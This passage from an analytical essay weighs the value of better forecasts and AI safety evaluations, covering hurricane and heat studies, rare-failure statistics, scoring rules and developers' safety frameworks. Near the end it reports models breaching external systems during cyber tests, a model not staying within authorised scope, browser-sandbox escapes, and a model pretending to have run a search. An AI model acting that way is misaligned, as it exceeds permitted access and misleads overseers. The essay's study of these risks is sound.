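Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error, and β₂ is the extra damage and recovery spending for each unit of squared error. In counties with hurricane-force winds, β₂ was about $5.5 million. The average σ was 1.4 metres per second, so each metre per second taken off σ was worth about $15.5 million per county. No gain was found in counties with weaker winds.

The formula includes σ because large errors do disproportionate damage. If β₂ stays the same, forecast uncertainty costs β₂σ² in total, or about $10.8 million for a county with the average σ. Halving σ would save $8.1 million, and halving it again would save only $2.0 million. Each halving saves about a quarter as much as the one before, compared with half as much in the release example. However, this decline follows from the formula. Molina and Rudik estimated a single average β₂ for counties with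 hurricane-force winds, and did not separately measure whether improvements were worth less when forecasts were already good.

In 2007, after two disastrous hurricane seasons, the US government set up a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed had been falling by 0.4% a year, and then fell by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculated what the 26 later hurricanes would have cost if the slower trend had continued. They estimate that the faster progress reduced total costs, including spending on protection, by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The programme's total budget from 2009 to 2019 was about $250 million.

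The size of the saving is less certain than these figures suggest, because the estimate depends on the assumption that people protect themselves optimally and on damage records that miss some losses. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. Molina and Rudik reported the same 19% but $5 billion per hurricane in the 2024 abstract, and 23% and $2 billion in an intermediate version.

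### The claim of increasing returns

The earliest version, *The Social Value of Predicting Hurricanes* (Molina and Rudik, 2022), estimated a lower saving, 5%. It also reported "increasing returns" to better forecasts, meaning that for a forecast of average quality, the next improvement was worth more than the last one. The same small gain in precision was worth an estimated $120,000 to $200,000 more per county when the forecast was already among the more precise in the data than when it was among the less precise. This finding of increasing returns seems to contradict the formula.

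They linked this to Radner and Stiglitz's work. If very poor forecasts have no marginal value, the marginal value must rise at some point as accuracy improves. They also noted that with normally distributed information, the marginal value later peaks and falls towards zero. They therefore claimed that hurricane forecasts had not yet reached the peak.

The evidence for increasing returns was thin. The 2022 formula for the change in marginal value as σ rises is 96σ²β₄ − 10β₂, where β₄ is the extra damage for each unit of the error's fourth power. A negative result means increasing returns. The main estimate, with errors measured on the logarithm of wind speed, was −10.15 with a standard error of 5.53, which is significant only at the 10% level.

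If damage rose exactly with the square of the error, the formula would reduce to 2β₂, which is positive and means diminishing returns. The result was negative because the estimated β₄ was only 0.024, and it would have to exceed about 0.5 to make the result positive. A few very large errors can dominate an estimate based on fourth powers, so this one is a weak basis for a conclusion about the whole curve. In the 2026 revision, which measures errors in plain wind speed, Molina and Rudik instead say that an improvement tends to be worth more when the forecast is less certain.

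### Temperature forecasts and deaths

Everyday temperature forecasts are already very accurate. In the United States, the typical error in one-day-ahead forecasts fell from about 1.37 °C to 1.08 °C between 2005 and 2017. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) asked in *Fatal Errors* whether further improvements would still save lives.

Provided errors are small and people value their lives highly, more accurate forecasts reduce deaths only if the risk of death is convex in the forecast error, meaning that errors in the two directions, averaged together, cause more deaths than no error. Suppose 100 people in a region would die on a very hot day if the forecast were right, and 104 if it were two degrees too low. If 96 would die when it was two degrees too high, because people took extra care, the two errors would cancel out and better forecasts would save nobody. If 100 would die when it was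 too high, the average with errors would be 102, and better forecasts would save lives.

Which of these happens depends on how people respond. Shrader and colleagues call a response "appropriate" if it works best at the temperature people prepared for, so preparing for a temperature that is too high or too low increases the risk. They call other responses "protective". With these, preparing for worse weather than arrives can keep people safer than an accurate forecast would, as in the case where errors cancel out. Either kind of response is plausible, so they used data to find out which occurs.

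The researchers combined records of every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the forecast and actual temperatures in each county on each day. They controlled for the actual temperature so that they could compare equally hot or cold days with different forecast errors. They also followed deaths over the next few days to check whether errors caused additional deaths or only shifted their timing. Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, and forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them. Mortality risk was therefore convex in the forecast error, especially on extremely hot days.

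Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the standard deviation of forecast errors would save 2,200 lives a year; their March 2022 draft put the number at 1,700. Neither figure is enough to work out how many lives a second halving would save. Starting from the 2,200 estimate, it would save another 1,100 a year if extra deaths are proportional to the size of the error, or another 550 if they rise with its square, as in the hurricane formula.

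Shrader and colleagues value halving the errors at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of what the saved lives are worth by the usual US methods. The figure is lower because people have to do something to avoid the danger, such as cancelling plans or paying for air conditioning, and the costs of doing so offset much of the value of the lives saved. As in the hurricane study, they assume that people weigh these costs against the risk and stop when a little more protection is no longer worthwhile.

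The net figure is therefore sensitive to how well people choose their level of protection. If many underestimate the danger of heat and protect themselves too little, extra protection saves more than it costs, and the true value is higher than the net figure. The estimate of 2,200 lives depends less on the assumption that people choose well, because it comes more directly from observed deaths. For a decision about AI, the harm that a better test prevents would likewise differ from the test's value after subtracting the cost of the safeguards.

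Gains from more accurate forecasts might continue for a long time. For *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* (2026), Shrader, Thies and colleagues asked meteorologists how accurate temperature forecasts could become over the coming century. If the forecasters' expectations are right, heat deaths in the United States would be 18% lower by 2100, or about 25% lower with faster progress, according to an interview in Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026). Shrader says in the interview that the results contradict some people's view that weather forecasting has already delivered nearly all the benefit it can.

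The main projections assume that people will keep responding to forecasts as they do now. In the interview, Thies says that people may rely on forecasts much more as accuracy improves. This would increase the benefit on most days, but a rare failure could do more harm because people would no longer be prepared for one. He considers the overall effect an open question. In the release example, a more accurate test may lead the developer to act on more of its results, which adds value beyond what the formula gives, but it may also make the developer less likely to keep other precautions in place.

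### How much accuracy is left to gain

Diminishing returns matter less if forecasts are already close to the highest accuracy possible. Some uncertainty comes from ignorance and some from chance that no forecaster could foresee, and nobody knows the proportions for questions about politics, war or technology. The question has become more pressing because AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best people and may either level off at about that standard or go far beyond it.

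Daniel Reeves argues that the gains from better forecasting will level off. A 2010 study he co-authored compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already be close to the best anyone can do.

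The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond people. It argues that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by limiting team spending on players. The statistical model for films already used the number of cinemas showing each film and how much people searched for it online, which left less for a market to add. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about geopolitics, improve on a guess of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the markets for the football games improved on it by only 0.04.

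Reeves and his co-authors anticipated part of this reply. They repeated the comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing one, which should be easier to predict. The markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the model based on past wins and losses had an error of 13.5, so the advantage was still small. This result answers the complaint about evenly matched teams, but only for football. It also cannot show that accuracy is near its ceiling, because a market and a model may perform equally well when both lack the same information.

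The essay then estimates how much better forecasters could become. It uses a score on which GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, gets 0, professional forecasters get 35, and a perfect forecaster gets about 100. The best human team, called Samotsvety, gets 40 to 50. The essay makes three guesses about the ceiling by analogy:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as the markets improved on the statistical models in the 2010 study, it reaches 56.
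- If it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on other professionals, it reaches 65.
- Chess programs can now beat the best players even after giving up more than two pawns. If the best forecasters are as far from perfect as chess players are, which the essay rounds to three pawns, AI reaches about 85.

To make these scores easier to interpret, the essay gives the example of an event that will happen but that a prediction market gives a 50% chance. Forecasters with the three scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%, which is the basis for the essay's estimate that AI could improve markets by 4 to 12 percentage points.

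The calculation is rough, as the essay states. It uses approximate conversions, some made with AI help, and the figure of 50 for Samotsvety is based on the team's own account of its record. A reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. The chess figure is also hard to reproduce, because adding three steps of 15 points to a score of 50 gives 95, not 85. More importantly, each analogy assumes that a past improvement will be repeated or that one field resembles another. None is evidence about how predictable world events are, so the range of 4 to 12 points illustrates possible further progress but does not set a limit on it.

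Even so, an improvement of 4 points would be more useful than it sounds. A well-calibrated forecaster that gives an average of 54% to events that happen gives an average of 46% to those that don't. To do this on questions where the market probability is 50%, it typically has to move about 14 points away from 50%, because it sometimes moves in the wrong direction. The table assumes for simplicity that the forecaster always moves by the same amount, and shows what its forecasts would be worth to someone who can pay 50 to prevent a loss of 100. Perfect information would be worth 25 to that person.

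| Ceiling score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts given | Value | Share of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 7.1 | 28% |
| 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 8.7 | 35% |
| 85 | 62% | 26% or 74% | 12.2 | 49% |

She benefits so much because the market's 50% is exactly at her threshold. If she could prevent the loss for 5, her threshold would be 5%, and even the most accurate of the three forecasters would be worth nothing to her because 26% is still far above that.

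The ceiling also varies by question. Nobody can predict a football game with certainty the day before, however much they know. The essay suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be able to predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, though this assumes that decades of political choices can be predicted too. Whether a finished model has a dangerous capability is already a fact when the developer tests it, so the developer falls short of the full 4.5 only because its test is imperfect.

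## Rare and extreme outcomes

Some decisions about AI systems depend on a tail event, an unlikely outcome so harmful that it accounts for most of the expected loss. Accurate information about such an event can be very valuable, but it is hard to obtain and check because the cases that would expose an error almost never occur.

### Larger losses need better tests

Suppose the developer thinks its model has only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, but releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from an unprotected release is 10, as in the original example, and safeguards still cost 5. Safeguards are now worth using if the probability of danger is above 0.05%. If the 90%/10% test clears the model, that probability falls to 0.011%, so the developer can release it without safeguards. On average, the developer spends 0.5 on safeguards for flagged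 models and loses 1.0 to dangerous models that the test misses. The test is worth about 3.5, slightly more than the original 3.1, because it flags fewer models.

A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous to only 0.9%, so more than 99% of flagged models are harmless. The developer should still add safeguards to them, because 0.9% is about 18 times the threshold.

If the loss is 100,000, the same test is worth nothing, because the threshold falls to 0.005% and the probability that a cleared model is dangerous is still about twice that. The table shows how sensitive the test must be for a clear result to bring this probability below the threshold, if the false positive rate stays at 10%.

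| Loss | Threshold | Value of the 90%/10% test | Sensitivity needed for any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3.5 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0 | 95.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0 | 99.55% |

Each time the loss grows tenfold, the share of dangerous models that the test can miss and still be useful falls to a tenth. With a loss of 100,000, each percentage point of sensitivity above the minimum of 95.5% is worth 1.0, about ten times as much as in the original example. The value of accuracy was similarly concentrated in the hurricane study, where more accurate forecasts had measurable value only in counties with hurricane-force winds.

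Mistakes about the test's accuracy also do more harm. If the developer believes the sensitivity is 96%, it expects to gain 0.5 by relying on the test. If the true figure is 90%, relying on the test instead raises its expected loss from 5 to 10.5. The developer therefore needs good evidence that the test misses fewer than 4.5% of dangerous models, and such evidence is scarce when dangerous models are rare.

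### How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

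Three hundred trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million such trials. A system that fails once in a million trials on average has a 37% chance of completing a million trials without a failure. But at a million requests a day, it would fail about once a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. People now send language models billions of requests a day.

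A developer would have to try its test on about 67 dangerous models without a miss to show that the test misses fewer than 4.5% of them. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, the developer would need about 67,000 models to find 67 dangerous ones. It could train dangerous models on purpose, but then it would have to assume that the test catches these as often as it catches models that became dangerous by accident.

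The rule also requires the developer to fix the number of trials in advance. A developer that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 trials in a row without a failure, even if it has changed nothing and the system fails 1% of the time.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and a related one. Developers usually see failures in testing and fix them or plan for them. They then want to know how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure they haven't seen. The paper's method puts an upper bound on that probability. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

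Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI agents writing software, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed about 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. If no session had failed, 30 would have been enough under the rule of three. The true probability of meeting a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly.

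Neither method accounts for how much damage a failure does. Suppose a precaution costs 5 each time someone uses a system. If a failure costs 100, the precaution is unnecessary once the failure rate is below 5%, which takes 60 clean trials to show. If a failure costs 100,000, the failure rate must be below 0.005%, which takes 60,000 clean trials to show. The number of trials rises in proportion to the loss, so no number is enough if the loss has no limit. Li and colleagues make the same point about every method based on sampling, because an event too unlikely to detect could still do enough harm to account for most of the expected cost.

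### Estimating failures too rare to observe

One way to estimate how often a rare failure happens is to make it more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it is more likely to answer harmful requests, then sample its answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was a thousand times as likely under the altered model, the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000.

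This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Tests with only a few answers per request had missed many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

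Importance sampling estimates the risk from one request at a time. A developer that has tested only a thousand requests also needs to know how bad the worst of a million future requests will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test request, the probability *p* that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, which is above zero even for requests the model nearly always refuses. They then convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

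As a hypothetical example, suppose that the riskiest request in 100 typically has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a one in 100 chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a one in 10 chance. A developer that tried only 1,000 requests, once each, would probably see no harmful answers.

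The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

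The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

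The method assumes that future requests resemble the sampled ones. Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Microsoft's Phi-4 had roughly a one in a million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack. An attacker can make such failures common by searching for wordings that cause them.

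Angell and colleagues then used their probability estimates in an extreme-value forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Using estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests, they reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they had split the set at random, so the two parts were bound to resemble each other.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, tested whether past conversations can be used to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For three releases in the GPT-5 series, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4, the latest of the three, was 21-fold. The simulation predicted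 that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated product and the real one, and changes in what users asked mattered less.

Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, the upper bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 trials with no failures. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

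### Why ordinary scores overlook rare events

Even with a large record of forecasts, the usual scores may not show who predicts rare events well. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, safeguards cost 5 per model and the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them is 1,000. Safeguards are then worth adding when the probability of danger is above 0.5%. One forecaster says 1% for every model and another says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.00990 and 0.00998, a difference of less than 1%. A developer that follows the first forecaster adds safeguards and pays 5 per model, while one that follows the second releases without them and expects to lose 10 per model.

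The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters better. The second forecaster's expected penalty is 0.070, 25% higher than the first's 0.056. But no score can make up for too few events. In a hundred forecasts, there is a 37% chance that none of the models is dangerous, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% does better on both scores.

The Brier score uses squared error, which also penalizes overestimates of rare events far more than underestimates that are wrong by the same factor. If the true probability is one in a million, estimates of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the first has a squared error 100 times as large. The underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake.

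Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that lets the user choose how to treat the two kinds of error. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the penalty is:

∫_q^p (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, as it often is when a method searches for a rare failure and finds none. The logarithmic score would make that penalty infinite. The number α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. If ε is negligible, α = 0 gives half the squared error, α = 1.5 penalises a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally, and α = 2 penalises the underestimate nearly five times as heavily.

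Parulekar and Liu used this score to compare ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. Their method usually did best when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised much more.

### Judging forecasts only by disasters

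After a disaster, people look for the forecasters who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. If people judge forecasts only when a disaster has happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

Suppose one of a thousand models turns out to be dangerous. An alarmist gave every model a 90% chance of being dangerous, while a careful forecaster gave this one 10% and nearly all the others much less. On the dangerous model, the alarmist's squared error is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.81. The alarmist also has a squared error of 0.81 on each of the 999 harmless models, but people check only the forecasts for the dangerous one.

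Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating a "perfect" forecaster, who knew everything that was predictable about each outcome, and an "extremist", who always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 over all outcomes, and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5%, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. The effect was strongest when outcomes were hard to predict and disappeared when they were highly predictable.

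Leaving out the ordinary cases is therefore a mistake, even for someone who cares only about the extreme ones. An alternative is to check, for every forecast, how much probability it gave to an extreme outcome and whether one occurred. Scores that do this rank the perfect forecaster first again. In some of the simulations, however, the ordinary logarithmic score, applied to all the data, identified the correct forecast more reliably than they did.

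People can also check a forecaster's accuracy by grouping cases to which she gave the same probability. If she gave each of 500 models a 1% chance of being dangerous, about five should turn out to be dangerous. For forecasts of 0.1%, the same check takes thousands of models.

### Does the probability matter if the loss has no typical size?

The examples so far assume a known loss, but the size of a disaster is often as uncertain as its probability. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, distinguishes forecasts of whether something will happen from the gains and losses that follow. The difference can be slight if outcomes follow a bell curve, but it can be considerable if they have "fat tails", meaning that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the total. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that "payoff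 swamps probability" when the tails are fattened, since an outcome more than one standard deviation above average becomes less likely but has larger consequences.

In 2022, Taleb and co-authors applied this criticism to research on superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and called the research a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored them wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the organisers chose events with probabilities between about 10% and 90%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that people who want precautions against catastrophe rely on probabilities too, whether or not they state them, because nobody can prepare for every conceivable threat. They ask what a prudent president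 would have done in late 2019 if early warnings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

A variant of the release example can test both positions. Suppose safeguards costing 5 would prevent any loss above 100, and such losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails. The chance that such a loss exceeds a larger amount *x* is (100/x)^α, where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a fatter tail, and these losses average 100α/(α − 1). The table gives the expected loss without safeguards. Its last column uses a tail index from an example in the book.

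| Probability of a loss above 100 | Tail index 3 (average loss 150) | Tail index 1.5 (average loss 300) | Tail index 1.15 (average loss 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 15 | 30 | 77 |

The middle row supports Taleb, because a forecaster who correctly says 1% hasn't given the developer enough information to decide. Safeguards are worth buying if the tail index is 1.15 but not if it is 3. The columns support Tetlock and colleagues. Whatever the tail index, some tenfold change in the probability reverses the decision, so a developer that ignored probabilities would often choose badly.

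Taleb's objection becomes stronger as the tail gets fatter. If the tail index falls from 1.15 to 1.05, the average loss rises from 767 to 2,100, which raises the expected loss as much as nearly tripling the probability would. Such a small difference in the index is hard to estimate from past losses. With an index of 1.15, the worst 1% of losses account for about 55% of the expected total, and a record of 100 past losses has a 37% chance of containing none of them. At an index of 1 or below, the average is infinite, and the calculation justifies any expense for any probability above zero. Real losses have an upper limit, but the result then depends on where that limit is.

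A second calculation shows how much better forecasting could help when the size of the loss is known. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that superforecasters can catch 84% of real threats with a false positive rate of 50%, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. They describe these figures as rough and give two other settings for each group, one more cautious and one less. Suppose this skill carried over to a danger with a probability of 0.1% and a loss of 10,000. At the best of the three settings, the superforecasters' warnings would be worth about 0.9 to the developer and the ordinary forecasters' about 0.1. If the loss were 100,000, neither group's warnings would be worth anything at any setting, because the absence of a warning would not be reassuring enough.

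Forecasting skill may not carry over to rare events. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, with the benefits shrinking towards zero. When they wrote, nobody had tested superforecasters on such events, and they said that neither side of the debate knew how rare an event had to be before the benefits disappeared.

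## What AI developers and governments do with evaluation results

In the release example, the developer adds safeguards when the probability of danger is above 5%. The safety frameworks of real AI developers instead use a capability as the threshold, such as helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon, and set out what the developer will do once a model has it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have adopted one since. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the first.

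### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with a Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

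Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The company's experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

| Developer | Threshold | What the developer undertakes to do |
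|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Do the same during development |
| Anthropic | Significant help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing "ASL-3" protections or better ones |
| Anthropic | Ability to stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
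| Anthropic | AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage in high-stakes settings | Publish an account of the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk |
| Anthropic | AI that could automate the work of large research teams | Carry out listed projects on security, monitoring and alignment, and report on them |

The ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security controls against the theft of model weights. If a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic mainly promises to publish more information, and the policy does not commit it to changing its safeguards.

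Anthropic does not decide in advance which test scores count as crossing a threshold. Its first policy named specific evaluations, but the company dropped them in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It now has to argue from whatever evidence it has whether a model has crossed a threshold. A better test can therefore influence a decision as soon as it exists, but outsiders cannot easily tell beforehand whether any result would change what the company does.

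Developers also change the thresholds. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the latest version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors keep overall progress constant. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

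In established risk management, organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk before they analyse the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from established methods. Revising a threshold as models approach it may correct a mistake, but it also makes the original threshold a weaker guide to what the developer will do.

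### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. In such cases Anthropic adds safeguards as a precaution. It activated the ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025 and later judged their cost to be reasonable.

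The value of better evidence depends on what a developer does while the evidence is unclear. Suppose the developer in the release example runs a test with three possible results on 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The test clears 55 models, one of them dangerous, and flags five, four of them dangerous. The other 40, five of them dangerous, get an unclear result. The developer could then pay for a follow-up study that settles every unclear case.

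| Average per model | Safeguards added when unclear | No safeguards when unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safeguards | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected harm | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Total | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Total after the follow-up study | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Value of the study | 1.75 | 4.75 |

An unclear result leaves a 12.5% chance of danger, so the developer should add safeguards. If it does, the study is worth 1.75, all of it from removing safeguards that 35 harmless models didn't need. If the developer instead waits for proof of danger, the study prevents 5.00 of expected harm but adds 0.25 to spending on safeguards, so it is worth 4.75. Waiting for proof is worse even than adding safeguards to every model without testing, which costs 5.

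A cautious developer has less reason to pay for a conclusive study, and a delay in the results does less damage. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A clear answer might have been worth more to others, since Anthropic says its uncertainty weakened its case that the rest of the industry should act.

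In a February notice about its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. So it had committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A better test of that threshold could no longer change whether Anthropic wrote the report. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one.

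OpenAI gave precautionary High ratings in July 2025 and February 2026. With GPT-6 Astra, it went from suspecting a Critical level of cybersecurity capability to confirming it within a month. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level, and likened its response to the preparations it had made in June 2025 as its models neared the High level in biology. By 18 August it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After more evaluations, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

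The evaluations combined benchmarks with expert-led tests. In one test, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser, combined them to escape the browser's restricted environment, and then ran commands on the host computer, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI began taking precautions before it confirmed the rating. In August it paused a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. The later evaluations could therefore have changed its plans mainly by clearing the model, which would have let OpenAI drop some burdensome measures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's cyber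 capabilities would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems. Not all of this burden was due to the rating, because OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by another of its models.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating was confirmed, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and at first only a group of testers could use the model for them.

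### Results that held a model back

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model being tested for cyber capabilities breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations.

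The release example leaves out the risk of such incidents. The developer's test is worth 3.1 before subtracting the expense of running it. If the test has more than a 3.1% chance of causing a loss of 100, the developer is better off without it. Isolating the model more thoroughly lowers that chance but can make the test less realistic.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In September, Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These tests measured what the model tends to do, which capability tests alone do not measure. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. The test results evidently changed OpenAI's decision, although nobody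 can observe how much harm releasing the model would have caused.

OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An early review can be more useful than a more accurate one just before release, because a model used inside the company can do harm before customers have access to it. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It said that the new requirements slowed its releases.

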